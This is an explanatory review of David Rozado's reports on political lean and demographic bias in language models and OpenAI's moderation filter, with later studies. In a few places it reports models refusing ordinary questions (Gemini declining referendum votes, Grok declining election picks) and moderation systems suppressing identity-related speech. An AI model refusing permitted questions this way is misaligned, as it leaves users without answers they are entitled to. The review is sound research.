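# David Rozado's Manhattan Institute reports on political and demographic bias in AI

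## The three reports, their author and their publisher

David Rozado is a data scientist in New Zealand who studies political and demographic bias in software that works with language. Between March 2023 and January 2026 he wrote three reports on bias in large language models (LLMs) for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York. LLMs are AI programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they form the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

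In *Danger in the Machine* (2023), Rozado examined whether ChatGPT leans left or right and whether OpenAI, its developer, filters insults against some groups more strictly than the same insults against others. He returned to politics in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) and to the treatment of groups in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026). In 2023 he measured political leaning only with online quizzes. In the 2025 report he argued that such quizzes are a poor guide to how people use chatbots, and he added three other measures.

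### What each report covers

*Danger in the Machine* came out on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Institute labelled it an "issue brief", its shorter format. Rozado tested the version of ChatGPT dated 9 January 2023. That version refused some questions on one quiz, so he used answers from a December version there. He also tested OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate model that scores text for hate, threats and other banned content. He found that ChatGPT mostly gave left-of-centre answers to political questions, and that the filter often flagged a derogatory sentence as hateful when it named one group but not another. The brief also describes RightWingGPT, a model that Rozado trained to give right-leaning answers, as a demonstration that others could do the same.

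*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* followed on 23 January 2025. It covers 28 models: 20 public-facing ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others; 6 trained only to continue text; and 2 deliberately made to lean politically, one left and one right. Rozado wanted to know whether a political lean shows up in open-ended writing as well as in quiz answers, and whether different measures agree. His main finding is that most of the public-facing models produce left-leaning text, some much more than others. He warns that he worked mostly from an American standpoint and that the results may not apply to other countries. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them.

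The Institute published *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* on 8 January 2026. Rozado had 20 LLMs choose between two people in 24 invented situations, half with a good outcome for the person chosen (a promotion, a mortgage) and half with a bad one (a layoff, an eviction). He tested whether a label for sex or ethnicity changed the choice when everything else was equal. For good outcomes, most models picked women slightly more often than men, while differences by ethnicity were very small or absent.

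### David Rozado

Rozado received his doctorate in computer science from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2011, according to the University of Buckingham's page *Mr David Rozado*. Buckingham, in England, lists him as an honorary research fellow. His main post is in New Zealand, where he is an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic, according to the biography in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, on the funding site Manifund. The biography describes his background as computer science and computational social science, the study of society through large datasets. The title page of his 2023 brief lists his employer as Te Pūkenga, the national institute into which the government had merged New Zealand's polytechnics, including Otago.

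Rozado was working on bias in language software well before ChatGPT. In a 2020 paper in the journal *PLOS ONE*, he examined word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. If the name of one group is nearer to unpleasant words than the name of another, the software has learned an association from its training text. Rozado screened for such associations with long lists of positive and negative words. The 2023 brief draws on this paper for its definition of algorithmic bias and for the list of negative adjectives in its test of the moderation filter.

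His other line of work concerned the news. He and two colleagues used language models to track sentiment and emotion in headlines over time (2022), and he, Musa al-Gharbi and another colleague counted how often news outlets use words that denote prejudice (2023). He has applied similar methods to academic writing and, in a 2024 piece that the Manhattan Institute also published, to Wikipedia. The common procedure is to choose a set of words or names, score them automatically across a large body of text, and compare the scores between groups or political sides. Much of the 2025 report applies that procedure to text from chatbots.

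This history also gave Rozado a possible explanation for what he found. In 2023 he pointed to the left-leaning staff of news organisations, universities and social media companies, whose output he expected to dominate ChatGPT's training text. By 2025 he reasoned that news articles, academic papers and Wikipedia probably make up only a small part of that text, and he left open where the lean came from.

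### The Manhattan Institute

Antony Fisher and William J. Casey founded the Manhattan Institute in 1977 as the International Center for Economic Policy Studies, and it took its present name in 1981. It publishes the magazine *City Journal* and, in *Our Story*, calls itself a "national free-market think tank". In the 2023 report, the Institute's stated mission is to spread ideas that foster "greater economic choice and individual responsibility". The 2025 and 2026 reports instead describe it as a "community of scholars, journalists, activists, and civic leaders" committed to economic opportunity, individual liberty and the rule of law in America and its cities.

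The newer statement is broader, but neither version makes clear why a free-market institute would be interested in how chatbots treat men and women. The Manhattan Institute gives a better indication in its longer description of itself, where it lists "constructive alternatives to identity politics" among its aims, alongside school choice, public safety and economic freedom. The institute also states that it wants to influence public debate and supply policy expertise to government at every level.

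On its page *Research Integrity*, the Manhattan Institute describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. It says that it takes no institutional position on any policy issue, does no contract research and seeks no government grants, and that its scholars' conclusions are their own. It also says that scholars develop their research agendas with the Institute's president and senior staff. So the Institute may well leave Rozado free to report whatever he finds and still help decide which subjects get a report. It does not share the names of its donors with other organisations.

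A think-tank report is a document that an organisation with declared political aims publishes to affect policy. It can look much like a scientific paper, as Rozado's do with their methods appendices and endnotes, but it ends in recommendations to companies and governments, and no journal has sent it to outside referees, specialists who can demand changes or reject a paper before it appears. The Institute mentions internal policies, including conflict-of-interest rules for its fellows, but no outside review, which leaves more of the checking to readers. Rozado makes this easier than many authors do by placing material for all three reports, such as test questions, prompts and the models' responses, in open repositories, where anyone can score the responses again.

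### Other versions of the same work

Rozado first wrote up his tests of ChatGPT on his Substack newsletter. In March 2023, the month of the brief, the journal *Social Sciences* published part of the work as "The Political Biases of ChatGPT". That paper concerns the political quizzes, as its title indicates, so it is not evidence that referees looked at the tests of the moderation filter.

Rozado posted a shorter account of the 2025 report on Substack the day the report was published. On 4 March 2025 he put nearly the same text on arXiv, a public server for preprints, which are papers shared without waiting for a journal's review. The preprint has an abstract and numbered references, like an academic paper, but its models, four measures and ranking are those of the report, so the two count as one study.

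The 2026 report builds on Rozado's study *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), in which he had models compare pairs of CVs. He posted the study as a preprint in May 2025, and *PeerJ Computer Science* later published it. The report extends the idea to courts, hospitals, schools and other settings, with new documents and with ethnicity as well as sex. The journal's acceptance covers only the hiring study.

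### How companies build a chatbot

Rozado's political results depend on a distinction between two stages of training. An LLM starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds it raw text, mostly from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model learns grammar this way, as well as facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. If a user types in a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions. Companies seldom offer base models to the public as chatbots.

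Developers turn a base model into a conversational model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples that show good answers to requests. Many developers also have people or other AI systems judge the model's answers, then train the model towards the kind the judges prefer. People have more direct ways to affect a conversational model than a base model because they write the example answers, judge the output, and, at the company, write the guidelines for both jobs.

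In the 2025 report, Rozado compares conversational models with the base models they were built from. If a conversational model leans further left than its base model, the lean may have entered or grown during the later training. But Rozado notes that base models often produce incoherent text, which can look politically neutral only because it contains so little to measure.

Outsiders can also change a model's political lean by fine-tuning it. RightWingGPT and LeftwingGPT, the second of which was added in the 2025 report, are models given extra training on politically one-sided text. They serve as a check on that report's measures, since a method that could not tell them apart would be of little use on ordinary chatbots, where any lean is weaker.

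### Political tests and the two senses of bias

A political-orientation test is a questionnaire that places the person who answers it on a political scale. The Political Compass Test, a well-known example, presents statements on economic and social matters, offers a fixed set of answers, and converts the choices into a position on an economic axis and a social axis. It was designed for people, and a chatbot tends to reply in paragraphs, so a researcher has to either press it to choose an option or decide which option its reply comes closest to.

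"Bias" has two meanings in these reports. Political bias is a consistent lean to the left or right in what a model writes or answers. Demographic bias is different treatment of the same sentence or case when only the group named in it changes. In the 2023 brief, Rozado defines algorithmic bias in general as systematic and repeatable outputs that "unfairly discriminate against or privilege one group category over another", which is closer to the demographic meaning.

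People have long disagreed about what "unfairly" in that definition means, and Rozado sets out the dispute in the 2026 report. Supporters of individual fairness think a system should treat similar people alike whatever group they belong to, while supporters of group fairness think it is sometimes right to treat people differently so that groups end up with more equal results. His experiments change the label but keep the rest of the case the same, so they detect departures from individual fairness. By this test, a model that deliberately favoured a disadvantaged group would count as biased, though a supporter of group fairness might approve of it.

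Rozado adds that some of the conflict is mathematical. When groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, he writes, no imperfect system can give them both equal false positive rates and equal precision (the share of positive predictions that turn out right). This claim is a little too strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 200 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 of 200 in another. A lender approves 25 people from the first group, of whom 20 repay, and 40 from the second, of whom 32 repay. Precision is 80% in both groups, and in both the lender has approved 5% of those who would default. But it has approved only 20% of the good borrowers in the first group, compared with 80% in the second. The impossibility arises when that last figure must also be equal across groups, as most people would want.

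Political bias raises a separate problem, because sometimes one side is right about a fact. Rozado therefore separates factual questions from normative ones. Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question. The evidence does not support the claim, and he considers it legitimate for a chatbot to tell users that vaccines do not cause autism. Whether abortion or the death penalty is desirable is a normative question about what is right, which evidence alone cannot settle. He argues that AI systems should stay neutral or lay out a range of legitimate views on most such questions.

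His examples are clear, but many political disputes mix questions of evidence with questions of value. Evidence can address whether the death penalty deters murder, but not whether the state should execute murderers if it does. Questionnaire items on the death penalty, the minimum wage or environmental rules combine both kinds of question. A left-leaning score on such a test therefore cannot show how much of the lean comes from values and how much from a reading of the evidence, sound or not.

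Rozado has since taken up this difficulty himself. In the Manifund proposal, which also presents the psychologist Philip Tetlock as a member of the team, he separates a model's viewpoint preference (VP), its tendency to favour one side, from its epistemic integrity (EI), which covers accurate recall and even-handed weighing of evidence. He then defines ideological bias (IB) as

IB = VP × (1 − EI).

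A model that handles evidence perfectly has an EI of 1 and zero bias, however far it leans, while a model wholly insensitive to truth has an EI of 0, and its entire lean counts as bias. By this stricter definition, the 2023 and 2025 reports measure viewpoint preference. How much of that preference is bias depends on EI, which neither report estimates.

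## How the reports measured political leaning

### The questionnaires of 2023

For *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political-orientation tests. He typed each question into ChatGPT and entered its reply as the answer in the online version of the test. ChatGPT scored left of centre on 14 of the 15. The Political Compass Test, for instance, placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant, and the iSideWith quiz matched it with the Democratic, Green and Socialist parties. Only the Nolan Test classified it as moderate. Repeat runs gave similar results.

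The 14 results overlap a little, since one of the tests is a Spanish version of another. Rozado used the December version of ChatGPT only for the Pew Political Typology Quiz, which classed it as "establishment liberal". Neither detail changes the overall result. ChatGPT's answers opposed the death penalty and favoured a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy. Some questions, such as whether postmodern abstract art has value, had little to do with government. When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it usually replied that it had none.

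### RightWingGPT

Rozado then fine-tuned GPT Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, to lean the opposite way. He trained it on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 long answers on political subjects, at a computing cost of less than $300. He selected the answers by hand, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and enlarged the set by using another OpenAI model to reword the questions. He aimed for a conservatism that combined traditional social values, free markets, a strong military and some willingness to give up civil liberties for security.

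The resulting model, RightWingGPT, gave mostly right-leaning answers on tests that Rozado had excluded from its training, and the people who tried it in a private demonstration agreed that it leaned right. The experiment cannot show how ChatGPT acquired its own lean and is not evidence that OpenAI intended one. About three in five of the training examples were answers to political tests, so training on the test format may account for some of RightWingGPT's right-leaning results on other tests.

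### Objections to questionnaires

The main objection to all these scores is that they depend on how the researcher asks the questions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers flip when a researcher forces them to pick an option, and change again with small rewordings or in open-ended replies. Kamal and colleagues gave the test's 62 statements to four small open models in ten wordings. The wording shifted the scores, while technical settings such as output randomness made little difference.

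Kamal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without. The scores changed about as often after the neutral text as after the political text. People do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so the researchers doubt that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Their result also means that a change in RightWingGPT's score after fine-tuning does not prove that the political content caused it. The model's long right-leaning answers are better evidence that the content had an effect.

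Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to build a sounder questionnaire. They criticise the Political Compass Test because its makers have published little about how they developed it, and because some items are loaded or irrelevant (one concerns astrology). They added statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and put each statement to 11 models in 30 versions, some of which reversed its political meaning. For each political side, they took the share of statements from that side that the model agreed with and subtracted the share it disagreed with. The overall score is

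(right score − left score) / 2,

which runs from −1 for a fully left-leaning model to +1 for a fully right-leaning one. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and rejects 30%, and agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and rejects 60%. Its left score is 0.4, its right score is −0.2, and its overall score is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything gets zero, which is sensible, since it has taken no side.

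By this measure, Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, and that scores are often unstable. But models trained to follow instructions still leaned left, and further left than base models. The objection therefore applies more to the size of Rozado's 2023 scores than to their direction. There is also evidence that wording matters less when comparing models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites research by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing for under 2%.

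Both Kamal's and Faulborn's papers came out after *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, but the criticism was older, and Rozado had accepted much of it by January 2025. In response, he kept questionnaires as one of four measures and based the other three on free text, where he expected any lean to take subtler forms. He had each of the 28 models write 810 policy recommendations (30 on each of 27 topics) and 4,350 short texts about public figures (15 on each of 290 people).

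### Partisan phrases

Rozado borrowed his first measure from 2010 research on the American news media, which found that right-leaning outlets tended to write "death tax" where left-leaning ones wrote "estate tax". To apply the idea to chatbots, he compiled a list of partisan bigrams, two-word phrases that one party in Congress uses far more than the other. He took the record of congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022, removed common words, and calculated Pearson's chi-squared statistic for each remaining phrase, which is large when the two parties' use of the phrase differs far more than chance would explain. He discarded phrases that seldom appear in the *New York Times*, along with the 100 most common there, and kept the 1,000 most partisan phrases for each party. The Democratic list includes "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican list includes "southern border" and "religious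 freedom".

He then compared how often each model used these phrases with how often each party did. For this he used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how different two sets of proportions are. To calculate it for proportions P and Q, one first takes their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over all the phrases. The result, in bits, is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the two sides have no phrase in common. A model's score is

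JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans),

so a negative score means that its phrases are closer to the Democrats'.

For example, suppose the analysis used only two phrases, "gun violence" and "southern border". Democrats use them in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2, Republicans 0.2 and 0.8, and a model 0.6 and 0.4. The average of the model's and the Democrats' proportions is 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a divergence of 0.035 bits. The average of the model's and the Republicans' is 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a divergence of 0.125 bits. The score is 0.035 − 0.125, or about −0.09, so the model is closer to the Democrats.

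All 20 conversational models scored on the Democratic side. The base models did too, but much more mildly. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the scores with political ratings of the outlets from AllSides, a media bias company. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two other ways of calculating the difference gave similar results for the models.

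The check is good evidence that the phrases track political differences between texts. It does not establish that a score of zero is politically neutral, because adding the same amount to every outlet's score would leave the correlation at 0.80. One reason to doubt that zero is neutral is that RightwingGPT, which Rozado had built to sound conservative, scored only slightly Republican, while LeftwingGPT scored strongly Democratic. He suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". If so, some of the apparent lean in every model comes from ordinary vocabulary. Writers can also use a party's phrases to argue against it. For example, an essay opposing a higher minimum wage still has to mention the minimum wage.

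### Policy advice, public figures and quizzes

For his second measure, Rozado had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each piece of policy advice as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. He scored these −1, 0 and 1, and averaged the scores. The advice from every conversational model was mostly left-leaning. Advice from base models also leaned left, but generally less, and the two deliberately slanted models mostly leaned as intended. This measure is closer than phrase counts to what readers usually mean by a political lean, because the labels describe the policies proposed. But it depends on how gpt-4o-mini classifies advice as centrist. If that model itself leans left, it may label mildly left-wing advice as centrist, which would make the measured lean too small, though it could also err in the other direction.

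The third measure is the tone of what models wrote about 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and leaders of Western countries. Rozado used neutral prompts, such as a request for the most important facts about a person, and gpt-4o-mini labelled each text as negative, neutral or positive. Conversational models wrote more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right. Base models showed a much weaker difference in the same direction. Some of the gap might reflect the figures' records or how the press has covered them, since even a fair writer would describe a politician with a criminal conviction less favourably.

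For his fourth measure, Rozado returned to questionnaires, giving each model the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test ten times each. He added randomly chosen neutral instructions before and after each question so that no single wording would decide the result, and used gpt-3.5-turbo to match the replies to the permitted answers. Averaging over wordings addresses part of the criticism, but the models still had to choose an option. On average, the conversational models scored left of centre on both economic and social questions, while base models scored near the centre.

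### The combined ranking

Rozado combined the four measures into one index. Since they use different units, he converted each result into a z-score, which is the result minus the average for all models, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the results are). He then averaged each model's four z-scores and ranked the 20 conversational models from least to most biased. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b was first, followed by xAI's Grok Beta and Mistral 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth and GPT-4o seventeenth. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were last.

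The index compares models with each other but does not show how far any of them is from the political centre. Three models with raw scores of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 would have z-scores of 1, 0 and −1. So would models with scores of −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9, although all three lean much further left. If every model leaned right, the index would still rank one as the most left-leaning. Rozado's statement that the least biased models still have a moderate left tilt must therefore be based on the separate measures.

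The four measures are also not fully independent. The phrase counts, policy labels and tone scores all come from the same texts, and gpt-4o-mini produced both the labels and the tone scores. An oddity in how a model writes about politicians, or in how gpt-4o-mini labels and scores political text, can therefore affect more than one measure. Agreement between the measures is still informative, because counting phrases requires no AI judge and the quizzes use separate answers. Rozado notes that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

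Model size may also have affected the ranking. Wherever the names give the sizes of models in the same series, the smaller one ranks as less biased. The versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rank fourth, ninth and eleventh, while the 2-billion version of Gemma ranks first and the 7-billion version sixteenth. Smaller models may have weaker leanings, or they may write less clearly and so give the measures less to detect. Later research is divided on whether size matters. Barmettler cites a paper by Exler and colleagues that, according to its title, found that bias increases with size, and another in which Peng and colleagues found no such link.

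### Where the lean might come from

Three of the four measures placed the base models mildly to the left, which suggests that some of the lean is already present after pretraining. Rozado reasons that a model trained to predict text will tend to repeat the views most common in its training text. Conversational models often leaned further left, perhaps because the people who write and judge example answers bring in their own views or guess at what their employer wants, without anyone intending a political result.

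The weak point in this argument is still that base models produce incoherent text, even though Rozado gave them a few sample questions and answers before each quiz item. He therefore allows that later training might be neutral. To settle this, a developer would need to test the same model at several stages of training, using a measure that works at every stage.

In Barmettler's tests, Chinese and Western models gave similar political answers to questions in German. He takes this as evidence that pretraining text isn't the main cause of their political leaning, which would point to later stages of training. The inference is weak, since Chinese and Western companies may train on much of the same internet text.

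### Later measurements

Tests of newer models show how much a ranking like Rozado's can change. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked current models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Gemini, which had come last in Rozado's ranking, was now the most balanced. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab describes as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%.

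The *Post* asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable. But 30-word answers leave little room for a second point of view, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. OpenAI could not reproduce the findings. The questions came from researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, who had asked 10,000 Americans to judge longer answers from older models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats in that study perceived a left-leaning slant. That finding makes it harder to dismiss the lean as a product of one researcher's scoring.

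Gemini did less well in a test by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions on news topics. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots, of which only Grok's results had moved noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

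Researchers at the University of Copenhagen gave models a questionnaire from Denmark's 2022 election and placed them at the centre or to the left of it, according to the university's *Researchers* (2026). Barmettler found the same general pattern in Switzerland, but only on one kind of test. He gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates they agree with, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with left-wing parties. He then had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 real referenda, using the government's official summaries. Gemini refused almost every question in the main version, and the other eight mostly agreed best with centre and centre-right parties.

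For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between a party's place from left to right and the model's agreement with it. The correlation averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire, where agreement fell towards the right, and +0.34 on the referenda, where it rose. His preferred explanation is that left-wing parties more often support change, while a cautious model rejects proposals once it sees a specific bill. Grok, for example, voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referenda and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate. Eight models are a small sample, and the move from four possible answers to two may explain part of the difference. The result still matters for Rozado's 2025 report because none of the report's free-text methods asked a model to decide on an actual bill, though Barmettler overlooks those methods when he writes that earlier researchers relied exclusively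 on abstract questionnaires.

The largest partisan gap comes from a test that gave models the least room to stay neutral. On 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US election races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican about 92% of the time. Across all answers, including refusals, GPT chose a Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,437 answers (75%) and Grok chose a Republican in 952 (66%), based on counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study's public data.

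Both models could search the web, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) notes that they differed sharply in their sources and search patterns, which may have contributed to the gap. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the original question.

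Real users rarely receive such recommendations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that researchers at Princeton had 160 Americans ask election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was on, answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Rozado's 2025 methods could not have detected this shift because he tested the models without any user history.

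## Tests of unequal treatment by sex, ethnicity and other groups

Some tests of demographic bias change only the group named in a text. Social scientists have used this design for at least fifty years, for example by sending employers matching job applications under different names. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues call these tests correspondence experiments and apply them to LLMs. Rozado used the design in 2023 on a filter that scores sentences, and in 2026 on models that choose between two people.

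### OpenAI's moderation filter

For the 2023 brief, Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences. He inserted each of 78 group labels into every sentence and had OpenAI's moderation filter score the results for hate. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the filter flags a text when its score passes a threshold, as Brian Chau explained in UnHerd (2022).

The same insults scored higher on average when they named women rather than men, liberals rather than conservatives, and Democrats rather than Republicans. The brief reports the size of these gaps as eta squared (η²), the share of variation in the scores associated with the group label. It was 0.078 for women and men, 0.066 for eight labels for the political left and right, and 0.024 for four labels for the two parties and their voters. Whether a sentence named women or men accounts for about 8% of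 the variation, and most of the rest presumably comes from the adjective and the template.

Eight per cent sounds small, but some insults are much worse than others, so the scores would vary a great deal even if the filter ignored the group. For two groups of equal size, eta squared converts into the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = 2√(η² / (1 − η²)).

This gives 0.58 for women and men, which is usually considered a medium-sized gap. The conversion does not work for the political comparisons, because their figures also include differences between labels on the same side, such as "leftists" and "left-wingers". Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives.

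He concludes that the filter is often stricter about insults to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. He concedes some exceptions. The filter gave old people, poor people and people with little education fairly weak protection, and few people think of Democrats as disadvantaged. In his full ranking, "Blacks" came second and "African Americans" nineteenth, although the labels largely describe the same people. "People without a disability" scored higher than Native Americans, and "right-wing people" scored higher than "leftists". Perceived disadvantage cannot explain these results, which suggests that the filter also reacted to particular words, such as "disability".

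The brief describes its results as differences in how often the filter flags a sentence, but its charts show average scores. If the threshold were 0.5, the filter would flag both versions of an insult that scored 0.9 about women and 0.6 about men. If the scores were 0.55 and 0.45, it would flag only the version about women, although the gap would be smaller. Rozado shows one sentence that the filter flagged when it was about women but not when it was about men. Readers cannot tell from average scores how common such cases were.

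A developer can use the scores to block a message or warn a user, so unequal scores could lead to unequal enforcement. But the scores are not evidence of what ChatGPT writes about women and men, because the filter is separate from ChatGPT.

### How the filter's gaps could arise

OpenAI had described the problem seven months before the brief came out. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that an earlier version of the filter had classified the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful. Names of groups that people often insult appear in many hateful training examples, so a model can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. In one dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful.

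To correct this, OpenAI's researchers added 69,000 artificial examples. Some used templates that call a subject selfish, foolish or narrow-minded. Such an example counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people, such as Latinos, and as safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. The additions improved the filter's detection of hate, but Markov and colleagues wrote that they "could not fully eliminate" the bias.

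The correction may have contributed to Rozado's results, since his test sentences closely resemble those templates. If OpenAI filled the templates with women more often than men, or with ethnic minorities more often than social classes, the filter would have learned to score his sentences unequally.

OpenAI's definition of hate may also explain some of the gaps. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers a newer version of OpenAI's filter, limits the category to attacks based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. Attacks on any other group count as harassment, which OpenAI did not yet offer as a category when it published its 2022 paper. If the older filter drew a similar line, it was working as intended when it gave low hate scores to insults about the old, the poor and supporters of political parties.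 Chau made a related argument in UnHerd, attributing the filter's design to the protected classes in discrimination law, not to partisan staff. But neither the definition nor the law explains why insults about women scored higher than those about men, or insults about Democrats higher than those about Republicans, because both groups in each pair have the same status.

Other companies' systems also treat insults about race or sex as more hateful than insults about politics or class. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, including OpenAI's newer filter. Hateful sentences averaged 0.79 for race, 0.77 for gender, 0.58 for class and 0.56 for ideology. The gender figure combines nine labels, so it doesn't show whether sentences about women still score higher than sentences about men.

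A higher score does not always benefit the group concerned. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) reports an audit in which five moderation systems, including OpenAI's, were more likely to suppress speech related to identity groups than other speech. A filter that readily blocks insults about disabled people may also block disabled people's descriptions of their own lives.

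### Choosing between two people

For the 2026 report, Rozado had ten LLMs write 1,200 documents, 50 for each of 24 situations. The documents included op-eds, medical reports and managers' assessments. He then gave 20 LLMs two documents at a time, each headed by a person's name and sex, and asked them to choose one person. Every model judged every pair twice, with the names and sexes swapped the second time.

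Suppose the model is an editor choosing between two op-eds. In the first round, the first op-ed has a woman's name on it and the second has a man's. In the next round, the names are swapped and the op-eds stay in the same order. A model that always picks the better op-ed will choose the woman once and the man once, and so will a model that always picks the first op-ed. Neither quality nor position can therefore move the women's share of the picks away from 50%.

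The results also show the label's net effect across pairs. Pairs in which the woman and the man each won one round add equally to both overall shares. The difference between those shares therefore equals the share of pairs in which the woman won both rounds minus the share in which the man did. For good outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, women's overall share was 56.4% and men's was 43.6%, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. This means that women won both rounds in about 13 more of every hundred pairs than men did.

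| Comparison | Result | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, name and sex given | Women chosen in 56.4% of decisions | 0.26 |
| Good outcome, name only | Women chosen in 54.1% | 0.16 |
| Bad outcome, name and sex given | Men chosen in 51.3% | 0.05 |
| Good outcome, by position | First-listed person chosen in 57.2% | 0.29 |

Cohen's h measures the distance between two percentages, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Here it compares the women's share with the men's, or the first position's share with the second's. Each value would be about half as large if the comparison were with an even 50%. Each figure on sex is based on almost 24,000 decisions, so even the 51.3% is statistically significant, though the difference is too small to matter much.

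Women had a significant advantage in 10 of the 12 situations with a good outcome. The two exceptions were medical decisions about an organ transplant and about whom to treat first. In the situations with a bad outcome, the only significant difference was that models were more likely to blame the man for a couple's conflict.

The models chose women for promotions more often than they chose men for layoffs and evictions. If they had a general preference for women, the two rates would have been about equal. The preference for the first-listed person also mostly disappeared when the outcome was bad. This may be because the documents in those cases differed more clearly, so the label and the position had less effect. Rozado has published every decision, so researchers could test this by counting how often a model chose the same document in both rounds.

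A document's position mattered slightly more than sex. The evidence for this position effect is less well controlled, because the same document came first in both rounds, so stronger documents might have come first more often by chance. But Rozado found a larger position effect in his earlier hiring study, where 22 models chose the first of two CVs in 63.5% of decisions and the woman in 56.9%. 21 of them significantly favoured the first CV. A company that used such a model and always listed applicants alphabetically would give an advantage to people whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

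For ethnicity, Rozado labelled people as black, white, Asian or Hispanic and gave them names common in that group. Most models showed no significant difference for good outcomes. Across all decisions, models chose white people slightly less often, with a Cramér's V of 0.035, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. That difference disappeared when he removed the ethnicity label but kept the names. No model showed a significant difference for bad outcomes.

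The result without labels is weak evidence that models ignore ethnicity, because common names may not reveal it clearly. Gaebler and colleagues instead chose names that strongly signal a person's race, then asked the models to identify it. In most cases, the models' answers matched the intended race more than 90% of the time.

### Artificial documents and forced choices

LLMs wrote all the documents in the 2026 report, and Rozado accepts that real ones might give different results. Real applicants vary more in how they write, and men and women may describe the same achievements differently. The documents may also have been unusually similar in quality. He raises this problem in the hiring study, where the CVs were closely matched. A slight preference can decide between two nearly equal candidates but might have no effect when one is clearly better.

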